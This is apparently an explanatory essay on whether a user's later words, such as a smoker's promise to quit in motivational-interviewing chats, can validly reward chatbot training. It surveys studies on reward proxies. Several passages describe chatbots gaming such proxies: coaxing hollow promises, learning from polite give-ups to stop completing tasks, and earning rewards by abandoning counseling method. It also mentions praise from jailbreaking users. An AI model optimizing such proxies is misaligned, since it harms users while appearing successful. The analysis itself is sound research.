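# Can a user's own later words serve as a valid reward for behavior change?

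## The question, motivational interviewing and three tests of validity

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counseling style in which the counselor draws out a client's own arguments for changing a behavior, such as smoking or heavy drinking. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have recorded MI sessions, scored what clients say and compared the scores with what the clients later did. The results now matter to AI developers because chatbots have begun to offer this kind of counseling and can be trained on users' replies. If the training counts promises to change as success, it matters whether those promises are a valid measure of actual change.

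Suppose a smoker has been talking to such a chatbot for ten minutes. The chatbot writes, "You've been thinking about this for a long time," and the smoker answers, "I'll throw the pack out tonight." A second program classifies the answer as a promise to change and gives it a high score. Training on that score makes the chatbot slightly more likely to write that kind of reply to other people, although nobody checks whether the smoker threw the pack out.

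Most of the parts of this example already exist. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested a chatbot called MIBot on 106 smokers. Their main measure, the smokers' confidence that they could quit, was 1.7 points higher on a 0–10 scale a week after the conversation than before it. They also used a program to label the smokers' sentences and calculated what share of those about motivation favored quitting. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar program, a language model that sorts each client statement into talk for change, talk against change or neutral talk. The model counts each argument separately, so four reasons against changing add four to the tally. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame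 Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) compared AI counselors by how many statements in favor of change they drew out per session. The standard was professional counselors, whose sessions contained more than 20.

These researchers used the scores to grade counselors, not to train them. But when a system takes part in a conversation, its developers can easily use the same kind of score to train it.

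### Reward and policy

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it, for language models, as an exchange in which the model, or agent, acts by writing a response, and an environment reacts and returns a reward, the number that the model is trained to increase. The model's policy is its current probability of giving each possible reply at that point in the conversation. Over many thousands of conversations, training makes replies that earned a high reward more probable and replies that earned a low one less probable.

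The method is convenient because nobody has to write down what a good reply looks like. But it also leaves training with only the reward to go on, so training strengthens a reply that raised the reward for a bad reason as much as one that raised it for a good reason.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form, the reward comes from people's judgments of the replies. Developers train a separate reward model on those judgments and use it to score replies. *MIThinker* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to an MI counselor, stays fairly close to this pattern. Its reward is the sum of three scores for the model's reasoning before it replies: whether the reasoning has the required format, whether it agrees with a reference version, and whether a reward model trained on human preferences rates it as reasonable. All three scores concern the counselor's side of the conversation.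 A reward computed from "I'll throw the pack out tonight" comes from the person the system is trying to influence, and the system's own replies can change what that person says.

### Verdicts and forecasts

A user's later message can serve training in two ways, which need different evidence. First, it can be a verdict on the reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO answer, gets a full sentence and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The verdict can also be less direct. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues) points out that people who get an unexpected response tend to rephrase the request, express frustration or move on to another task. In such cases the user is well placed to judge, because users can see the reply and know what they asked for.

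"I'll throw the pack out tonight" is a forecast of the speaker's own conduct. The predicted act would happen hours later and out of sight, and the speaker is not an especially good authority on whether it will. A smoker can mean it and still light up at eleven, or can say it to end the conversation politely. Another smoker would have thrown the pack out anyway. Some messages combine a verdict with a forecast, as in "That helped, I'll throw the pack out tonight." The question here is whether the forecast can stand in for the conduct.

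### What MI counselors listen for

William Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, first described motivational interviewing (MI) in 1983. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (2023), he recalls that it began during a sabbatical in Norway, when a group of therapists kept interrupting his demonstrations to ask why he had picked up one thing the client said and not another. Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller count more than 2,000 controlled trials of MI since then in *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (2025). According to Miller, between two-thirds and three-quarters of trials have reported significant benefits, with small to medium effects on average and a lot of variation between studies, sites and counselors.

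The method starts from ambivalence. Many smokers want to quit and also want to go on smoking, and a counselor who argues for quitting tends to provoke the case for smoking. An MI counselor therefore tries to let the client make the argument for change. Researchers call anything a client says in favor of changing the behavior change talk, and anything in favor of keeping it sustain talk. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein persuaded MI researchers that these categories were too broad, because wanting to quit, being able to quit and promising to quit are different things to say. The kinds of talk that Miller now distinguishes look like this when the client is a smoker:

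| Kind of statement | Change talk | Sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want to be done with this." | "I like smoking." |
| Ability | "I could get through an evening without one." | "I can't cope at work without them." |
| Reasons | "If I quit, this cough might go." | "If I quit, I'll put on weight." |
| Need | "I have to stop before the baby comes." | "I need something for my nerves." |
| Commitment | "I'll throw the pack out tonight." | "I'm going to keep smoking." |
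| Activation (leaning toward action) | "I'm willing to give it a go." | "I'll probably carry on for now." |
| Taking steps | "I left my cigarettes at home today." | "I bought a carton yesterday." |

Commitment language is the kind of talk that most resembles a result, because it binds the speaker to act, or not to act, in a way that expressing a want or need does not. *How Does Motivational Interviewing Work?* (Amrhein, 2004) presents a model in which commitment language links a person's desire, ability, need and reasons to their behavior. Commitment language is therefore the obvious candidate for a reward.

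The counselor's main tool is the reflection, a statement that restates what the client has said, often selecting or sharpening part of it. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counselors, gives the example of a client who says, "I drink because I am lonely." The counselor guesses at the reason and replies, "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." The client's response shows whether the guess was right.

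A counselor's reflections also steer the conversation. Suppose the smoker says, "I know it's killing me, but it's the only break I get all day." Answering "You're worried about what it's doing to you" would take the conversation in a different direction from "It's the one moment that's yours." MI counselors lean toward the worry, and SAMHSA accordingly describes reflective listening as both an expression of empathy and a way to selectively reinforce change talk. If developers used change talk as a reward, reinforcement would go both ways: the counselor's replies would strengthen the client's talk, and the client's talk would strengthen the replies that preceded it. Miller notes that people can use some of the same techniques in self-serving ways. This concern led him and his co-author Stephen Rollnick to add compassion, a commitment to the client's best interests, to their account of what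 MI is, but a reward based on talk includes no such commitment.

### The causal chain

Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), arranged these pieces into a causal chain. Training makes counselors more skillful at MI. Skillful MI brings out more change talk and less sustain talk. Change talk builds into commitment, and behavior change follows. Miller and Rose call the part of the chain that runs from technique through talk to behavior the technical hypothesis. They also propose a relational hypothesis, that an empathic and collaborative counselor helps people change whether or not the effect passes through anything the client says.

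The idea that talking might itself help people change goes back to two theories in social psychology. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their views clash with what they have said or done, and they adjust one to fit the other. In Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing how they behave. CASAA's *Project ELICIT*, a research plan from the addiction center at the University of New Mexico, states the resulting idea that clients "will convince themselves to change as they hear themselves speak."

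The separate links have a fair amount of support. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2016), a review of 37 studies, found that clients voiced more change talk when clinicians practiced MI as intended, and that such talk went with better outcomes. *How does brief motivational intervention work?* (Gaume, Bertholet and colleagues, 2012), a study of short alcohol counseling sessions with young men, also found that some counselor skills predicted more change talk, but the total amount of change talk did not predict how much the men were drinking six months later. Only one component did, which combined statements of ability, desire and need. A chatbot rewarded for total change talk in that setting would have been optimizing a measure with no detectable connection to later drinking.

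CASAA also acknowledged that the evidence for the chain was mainly correlational, and proposed to test the chain experimentally by training 140 clinicians, some with extra practice in drawing out change talk. The plan treats client talk as a benchmark of good practice on the ground that it predicts outcomes. Using talk as a reward involves the same inference, but an optimizer then searches for whatever raises the benchmark.

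### Measurement, prediction and response to training

Three tests can establish whether the score is a valid reward.

The first test is measurement, because a score that depends on who assigns it cannot measure anything about the user. Different coders, human or automatic, should give the same words the same score. Coders rate how firmly a statement commits the speaker, usually from -5 to +5. "I'll throw the pack out tonight" is easy to score, but adding "probably" makes it harder. Miller classes "probably will" as a leaning toward action, not a promise, so the coder has to decide how much to lower the score. Typed messages also leave out gestures. Miller and Rose report that Amrhein's coding took these into account, and that a slight shrug along with a promise signaled that the client was much less likely to keep it.

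The test of prediction is whether clients with higher scores change more later. Researchers score recorded sessions, wait weeks or months, and compare the scores with what the clients did, preferably using verified outcomes such as urine or breath tests rather than self-reports. They also need to adjust for each client's behavior at the start, because someone who smokes three cigarettes a day may find it easier both to promise to quit and to do so than someone who smokes thirty.

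The most important test of a reward is response to training. Someone alters the replies to raise the score, then checks whether behavior changes too. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate outcomes, early measures they use in place of the later outcome they care about.

Even if smokers who promise to quit are more likely to do so, a chatbot that gets more promises may not produce more quitting. Miller and Rose remark that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to make it so. They find it plausible that a good session sets off some private event in the client, something like a decision, which leads to both the promise and the change. The promise would then be a sign of change but not a cause of it. They compare it to an engagement ring, which is a visible sign that two people have decided to marry but is not the decision itself.

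The smoker's chatbot shows how this could go wrong. Before training, it asks open questions, and the smokers who say they will throw the pack out are mostly those who have decided to quit, so the promise predicts quitting well. During training, the chatbot happens to try "Can you promise me you'll throw the pack out tonight?" and many more people say yes, including some who are tired, polite or want to go to bed. The score rises, so training makes the question more common. Yet the number of smokers who have decided to quit may not have changed at all. The promise also predicts quitting less well, because it no longer separates people who have decided from those who haven't.

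Training on promises might still work. If Festinger and Bem are right about the effect of hearing oneself speak, some of the extra promises would change the people who make them. Under the relational hypothesis, a chatbot that learns to get more change talk by listening more carefully might help its users through the listening, even if their words do nothing. All of these accounts are compatible with the same correlation between talk and behavior in recorded sessions. To tell which holds for a particular chatbot, researchers have to change its replies and find out what its users then do.

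## How a user's next message is turned into a training signal

Methods that learn from users' reactions start with a record of the conversation so far (x), the model's reply (y), and the user's next message (o). In the smoker's case, x is ten minutes of talk about smoking, y is "You've been thinking about this for a long time," and o is "I'll throw the pack out tonight." A conversation yields one such triple for each reply the user responds to. Kleine Buening and colleagues got about 50,000 triples from 14,000 logged conversations.

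The triple contains no score, so developers have to derive one. How much they can derive depends on what users write back. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% returned to the same request with a correction or more detail, and 5% repeated it unchanged. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, corrections made up 83% of what users wrote.

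Ordinary chat contains far more information about what was wrong with a reply than about what was right. A user's promise to quit smoking doesn't correct the reply, and a developer who counted it as a success would be treating it much like praise, which is rarer than correction.

### Labels for approval and complaint

The simplest approach is to classify o as approval or complaint and train on the label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, where people were mostly comparing models. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and its labels matched the researchers' own labels for 55% of messages in complete conversations. They then fine-tuned two small models with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each reply. KTO raises the probability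 of replies that drew approval and lowers the probability of those that drew complaints.

The results were mixed. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. It was 6.09 before training and 6.09 or 6.15 after, depending on which collection supplied the conversations. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3. Mistral-7B started with much lower scores and improved in most of the comparisons.

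Reducing a complaint to a label also discards most of its information. "Could you label the y-axis?" shows both that the user was dissatisfied and what to fix. Liu and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the poor reply and the complaint, and asked it for a better reply. Training on 20,000 of these replies raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score to 6.68 or 6.86, but its WildBench score remained below its starting value, at 24.5 or 23.4.

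GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models trained on its replies, so some of the gain may have had nothing to do with users. To check, the researchers had it answer the same requests without seeing the complaints. On MT-Bench, the replies that used the complaints made better training data in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, they made worse training data in all four, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, Mistral scored 31.8 after training on replies that used WildChat complaints and 51.7 after training on replies written without them. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

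Praise had a different problem, which was that some users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. The researchers found this when they read the requests that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safety training. The classifier could correctly detect that users were pleased with replies that the model shouldn't learn from. Similarly, a smoker might be grateful to a chatbot for agreeing that this is a bad month to quit.

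### Rewriting the reply

Jin and colleagues also used the content of complaints, in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. When a user comes back with a correction, the model rewrites its earlier reply in light of it. The rewrite, y⁺, and the original, y⁻, form a pair in which the rewrite counts as better. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate numerical reward. For each pair, it increases the quantity

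log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

π(y) is the probability of a reply under the current policy, and π₀(y) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply training responds to the pair. The quantity grows when the rewrite's probability, relative to the starting model, rises faster than the original's. Both probabilities also depend on the conversation and on a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from that user's earlier conversations.

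Many requests have no follow-up. For these, the researchers sampled 64 replies, scored each with a reward model that had access to the persona, and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. What the person wrote on other days affects the score, but the score is the reward model's estimate of how well a reply would suit that person.

Both versions did better than the comparison methods at personalization and at following instructions, and a study with human raters showed the same trend. The persona-based version won 77.9% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that has a language model choose between two systems' replies and corrects for reply length. Jin and colleagues found that the methods worked only if they filtered out low-quality data. For instance, they discarded every rewrite that the reward model scored below the original.

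The rewriting method also improved results in mathematics, where simulated users made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These comments were unusually trustworthy because human annotators had already marked where each solution went wrong. The simulated users therefore always pointed to a real mistake, which people predicting their own behavior cannot always do.

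Jin and colleagues expect people to write differently once they know that a model learns from their messages. They see this as an advantage, since users would give more feedback. But a classifier built on current messages may then fit later ones less well.

### Comparing token probabilities

Kleine Buening and colleagues get a training signal from o without classifying it or producing a new reply. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. After the user has answered, the researchers run the same model over its own reply a second time, now with o added to the prompt. A line above it explains that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. For the token yᵢ at position i, the signal is

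Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

This difference is the token's advantage. If the token becomes more probable once the model has the user's reaction, the advantage is positive and training reinforces the token. If it becomes less probable, the advantage is negative and training suppresses it.

The user who wanted only YES or NO complained about getting "YES, water is wet." Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the complaint to the prompt raises the model's probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.06. The advantage is log(0.8/0.5), or about +0.47, for "YES" and log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.30, for the comma. Training would then make the model somewhat more likely to open with "YES" and much less likely to continue after it. A single negative label for the whole reply would have made the correct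 answer less likely along with the unwanted words.

The researchers trained several small models on conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. They also trained one model on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table gives the scores for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after feedback-rich conversations | Qwen3-8B, after random conversations | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after feedback-rich conversations |
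|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark after training on the feedback-rich conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B made the largest single gain, on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on math and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model is good enough to use the user's message, since the model is its own teacher. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and a slight loss on math and coding.

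Irrelevant messages did little harm. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then writes, "What is 27*4?" The second message is unrelated to the email, so the probabilities of the email's tokens hardly change and the advantages stay close to zero.

The method also adapts quickly to one user. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, judges preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. They warn that the method could also reinforce evasive or misleading replies if users respond well to them. Other researchers have tested this risk directly.

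Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a result about what the signal measures. Under idealized assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their messages, the advantage of a whole reply satisfies

log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the value that the user privately places on the reply and Z is a normalizing term. In this ideal case, then, training increases the user's own satisfaction with the reply. A smoker's satisfaction with a reply may have little to do with whether the smoker quits. And if the future message were "I'll throw the pack out tonight," the model would have no complaint to correct. The calculation would reinforce whichever words the model found more fitting once it had the promise in its prompt, whether or not the pack went out.

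### Silence

Many users never respond to a reply at all, and it is tempting to treat their silence as disapproval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show why this is a mistake. Their signals are actions such as copying a reply, but the reasoning also applies to a thank-you. They write the observed signal as

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user is pleased with the reply and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that opinion and 0 if not. The signal Y is 1 only when both are 1. A 0 can come from a displeased user who would have copied a better reply, or from a user who never copies anything, whether pleased or not.

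Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of users like a certain kind of reply, and that 30% of those users, and no one else, copy it. Then 18% of all users copy the reply (0.6 × 0.3) and 82% don't. The users who like the reply but don't copy it make up 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7). A developer who counted every uncopied reply as a failure would therefore be wrong in 42 of every 82 cases, or slightly more than half the time.

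The share also varies with the situation. People copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a good conversational reply, so counting copies would wrongly favor the factual answer. The researchers' method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that the user was pleased with each reply and the probability that the user was disposed to act. It uses these estimates to divide each silent case among the three possible explanations, then trains the reward model on the weighted result. If the estimated shares are correct, the training objective equals, on average, the one that would result if users' preferences were fully known.

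To test this, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with known ratings and hid many of the positive ones, as if those users had said nothing. A reward model that treated silence as disapproval explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings on HelpSteer and 15% on UltraFeedback, while ImplicitRM explained 31% and 52%. The gap was widest when few satisfied users gave feedback. Because all the silence was simulated, the experiment shows only that the correction works when people fall silent in the way the model assumes.

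This problem is worse with promises to change. If Y* stands for quitting, Y = Y* × T can represent a smoker who closes the app and quits without producing a signal. But it cannot represent a smoker who promises to quit and keeps smoking, because the observed signal Y can never be 1 when Y* is 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume every observed signal reflects a real preference, and they name accidental clicks as an exception. In conversation, the more common exception is a user saying something to be polite.

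### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how courtesy affects a model that learns from it every night. A very small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day it attempted 30 purchases for a simulated user. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, and it carried what it had learned into the next day. Kongsilp carried out 127 of these runs in total, some lasting a simulated year.

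When the model's attempts were judged by the store's record of how well the purchase matched the request, its score on a fixed test rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts instead, it improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain.

Kongsilp then tried a separate model that classified the user's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. When simulated users reacted as people tend to, with some politely giving up, three of five runs collapsed after the first night and never recovered. One user had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5. The assistant bought nothing, and the user signed off with "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The classifier gave this the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, so the assistant was trained on the failed attempt. In each collapsed run, the assistant had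 trained on one to three such farewells that night and in effect learned to stop buying things.

The next version of the classifier first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then scored it. It mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 that the model reached when trained on the true outcome. The fifth had learned from a single give-up on its first night and fell to zero. But the stricter classifier accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with more than 20 for the true outcome, and by day 60 the other four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Nearly all the attempts they had learned from were genuine successes, and Kongsilp does not know why their scores declined.

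Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Some of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all the runs began at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a reaction classifier, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

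A better classifier cannot fix every case. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the customer sees the conversation but not the database in which the agent changes bookings and orders. Customers often thanked the agent warmly after it had made the wrong change. The classifier correctly judged them satisfied, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on customers' reactions, a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its overall score, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, which were included in both kinds of training, with scores of 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

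All of these users were programs, and Kongsilp wrote the shopper's habits. The guide for labeling the improved classifier's training data included a farewell almost identical to the one the earlier classifier had gotten wrong, so the improved classifier's success on the shopper is weak evidence that it would work on real people. The customer-service result depends less on such choices, because Kongsilp did not design that customer and the result follows from what the customer could see. A smoker who promises to throw the pack out knows even less about the outcome than the airline passenger did, because the smoker has not yet acted, while the passenger's booking was already right or wrong.

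Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only when the user could check the result, and proposes training future systems on what users do, such as returning an item or canceling a booking. These signals arrive late and have their own biases, but they can show a failure that polite words hide, as when a user gives up without buying anything.

### A simulated user's mood

With a simulated user, developers can ask the program for a number and avoid interpreting a reaction altogether. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model to be more empathetic in this way. Their simulated user is a language model with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply it works out how the reply would make such a person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message. The reward for the whole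 conversation is the last emotion score divided by 100:

r = e_T / 100

A conversation that ends with a score of 80 gets a reward of 0.8. It stops early if the score drops to zero and otherwise lasts up to ten turns.

Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, close to the best commercial models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Models that had to reason before each reply did best, while those that replied directly tended to settle into stock phrases such as "I'm here for you."

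The benchmark, however, uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, and by default the same language model plays the user in both. A score of 79.2 therefore shows mainly that training raised the score it was designed to raise. In casual conversation, which was outside the training topics, the gain was smaller, from 37.8 to 62.1, and a simulated user again supplied the score. Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score by explicit steps that others can inspect, but those steps do not show how a real person would have felt. Wang and colleagues do cite evidence that the scores correlate with an established questionnaire about relationships.

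Mood would also be an odd target for a conversation about smoking, because telling a smoker "One more won't hurt, you've had a hard day" might improve their mood more than any question about quitting.

### Rewards in counseling systems

*Tailored Conversations beyond LLMs* (Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune, 2025), which describes an MI system, comes closest to using change talk as a reward. The system has a dialogue manager, a small program that decides what kind of thing the counselor should say next. It chooses from 13 options, including reflecting, asking for information and giving a solution, and a language model turns the choice into a sentence. The conversations are with a simulated client about smoking, drinking or lack of exercise.

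The reward depends mostly on what the client says. The program earns 5 points when the client makes a statement in favor of changing the unhealthy behavior and loses 5 when the client makes one in favor of keeping it. Larger bonuses reward progress through the usual phases of MI. The program earns 50 points when the client expresses feelings. Once the client has done so at least twice, sharing personal information earns 100. After the client has shared two pieces of information, statements that show a new understanding earn 150, and acts related to planning earn 200, as much as 40 statements in favor of change.

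Galland and colleagues say the reward is designed to predict the outcome of therapy. They justify it with earlier meta-analyses, which linked sustain talk to worse outcomes and change talk to later reductions in risky behavior. The smoker's chatbot also depends on using a predictor of outcomes as a reward. Galland and colleagues' experiment does not test whether this is valid, because its simulated clients have no later behavior.

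Every three turns, the manager's upper level chooses one of six lower-level policies, roughly one for each phase, and that policy picks the counselor's moves. The full system's average reward was 394, compared with 235 for a language model with detailed MI instructions. The difference was statistically significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1).

A version without the two levels earned 290, still more than the instructed language model, by choosing "Give solution" at every turn. Galland and colleagues note that this may bring quick rewards from simulated clients but is not MI. So a program could beat the baseline on a reward made largely of client talk while abandoning MI, the method that gives client talk its meaning. Real smokers may not respond to constant solutions the same way, and the researchers had begun testing the full system with people.

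*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite reward. In its system, DACT, a language model rates each of the coach's turns from 1 to 5 on encouraging change talk, responding well to sustain talk, and empathy. The client's turns always receive zero reward, so a statement like "I'll throw the pack out tonight" adds nothing in itself.

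The client's words still matter indirectly. The judge first classifies the client's latest statement, for example as ambivalent or emotional, because the right response depends on it. And a good question may earn only a moderate score at first but draw out an answer that lets the coach do better later. To give the question credit for this, the researchers grow a tree of possible conversations. From one point in a conversation the coach tries several replies, the client gives several answers to each, and the branching continues for two rounds. They then pass the scores back up the tree. For each point n in the tree and each quality d,

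Q_d(n) = r_d(n) + γ × (the average of Q_d over the points that directly follow n)

At the last node of each branch of the tree, no turn follows, so Q_d(n) equals r_d(n). γ, which is at most 1, sets how much weight later turns get.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the coach tries a reflection that scores 3. The client might give one of two answers, one followed by coach turns that score 5 and the other by turns that score 3. The client's answers receive no score, so their values are 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which average 3.6. The reflection is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 6.24. A piece of advice that scores 4 but leads only to turns that score 2 is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 5.62, so the reflection has the higher value despite its lower immediate score.

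Training uses DPO on pairs of coach replies. A reply counts as better only if its Q is at least as high on all three qualities and higher on at least one, which prevents the coach from improving on one quality by sacrificing another. The simulated client is also trained in the opposite direction, to become harder to coach.

Across four kinds of simulated client, DACT averaged 4.24 out of 5. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.99 when its instructions included the judge's full scoring guide, and 3.73 with the same instructions as DACT. Only 0.33% of DACT's sentences broke MI principles, for example by arguing for change or giving unrequested advice, compared with about 12% for GPT-5.5. The scores come from the same kind of judge that guided the training, which favors DACT. In a separate check, an MI practitioner ranked pairs of replies without seeing the judge's preferences and largely agreed with them. These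 results suggest that Long and colleagues trained a coach with better MI technique. Their reward doesn't measure whether better technique helps anyone quit, so evidence for that has to come from other MI research.

Two other MI systems also reward only the counselor's side. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write a single reflection in response to a client's statement. The reward combines the reflection's quality, its fluency and its coherence with the client's statement, and the weight of each is adjusted during training. The exercise ends with the reflection, so there is no client response to score. *MIThinker* rewards the counselor's reasoning, and scores part of it by how closely it matches thoughts that a language model reconstructed from human counselors' replies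 in 90 recorded sessions.

None of these methods rewards anything a person did after the conversation. Kongsilp's comparison judge, which used the true result of a simulated task, comes closest.

| Method | User's words or reactions | Model's or counselor's conduct | Later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and complaint labels (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Rewritten replies (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, as guidance for the rewrite | Yes, as a filter on rewrites | No |
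| Persona-based rewards (Jin and colleagues) | Only through a summary of past messages | Yes | No |
| Token comparison (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| ImplicitRM (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, actions such as copying a reply | No | No |
| Nightly learning with a reaction classifier (Kongsilp) | Yes, simulated | No | No; true task results only in the comparison runs |
| RLVER (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, a simulated user's emotion score | No | No |
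| Two-level MI dialogue manager (Galland and colleagues) | Yes, a simulated client's statements | Only through bonuses for moving through the phases of MI | No |
| DACT (Long and colleagues) | No, client turns earn zero | Yes | No |
| Reflection writing (Min and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| *MIThinker* | No | Yes, the counselor's reasoning | No |

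## How client talk is coded and scored

To score a conversation, human coders or a program first divide the client's words into statements and label each one. A scoring rule then combines the labels into a single number. The choices at each step affect the result, and two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same pair of conversations in opposite orders.

### Dividing and labeling the talk

Coders usually work with utterances, meaning single complete thoughts, but it is not always obvious where one thought ends. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) describes AutoMISC, a program built to analyze the conversations between smokers and MIBot. It uses a language model to split each message into utterances and label them. Ali treats "I need help. I don't think I can do this on my own" as one utterance. But the model's instructions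 include an example from a coding manual in which a client says "I can't quit" and then makes the same point three more times in different words, which the manual counts as four utterances. Under that rule, the same promise made four times in one message would be counted as four promises.

Other projects divide the talk differently. AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 MI conversations labeled by experienced practitioners, gives each client turn one label, regardless of length. *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence* (Yokotani, 2021) split posts from an online self-help group for gamblers into two-sentence units. A message with four one-sentence reasons to quit would count as four statements if coded like the manual's example, two under Yokotani's method, and one under AnnoMI's.

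AutoMISC takes its labels from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), a manual that dates from 1997. Ali's version has 17 client codes. Eight cover change talk, with one for each of the seven kinds that Miller distinguishes and one for any other change talk. Eight matching codes cover sustain talk, and the last covers neutral talk, which includes questions, plain facts and following along with the counselor without taking a position.

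### Rating how strong a statement is

MISC labels don't distinguish a firm promise from a feeble one. In *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes*, Amrhein, Miller and colleagues (2003) coded both the category and the strength of statements in videotaped interviews with 84 people who used drugs. The categories were commitment, desire, ability, need, readiness and reasons. Strength ranged from -5 (strongly in favor of the habit) to +5 (strongly in favor of change).

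"I won't be using" is a commitment to change. A coder might rate the smoker's "I swear I'm done" +5, "I guess I'll cut down a bit" +1 and "I'm going to keep smoking" -4 (ratings invented for illustration). A count of commitments to change would treat the first two as equal.

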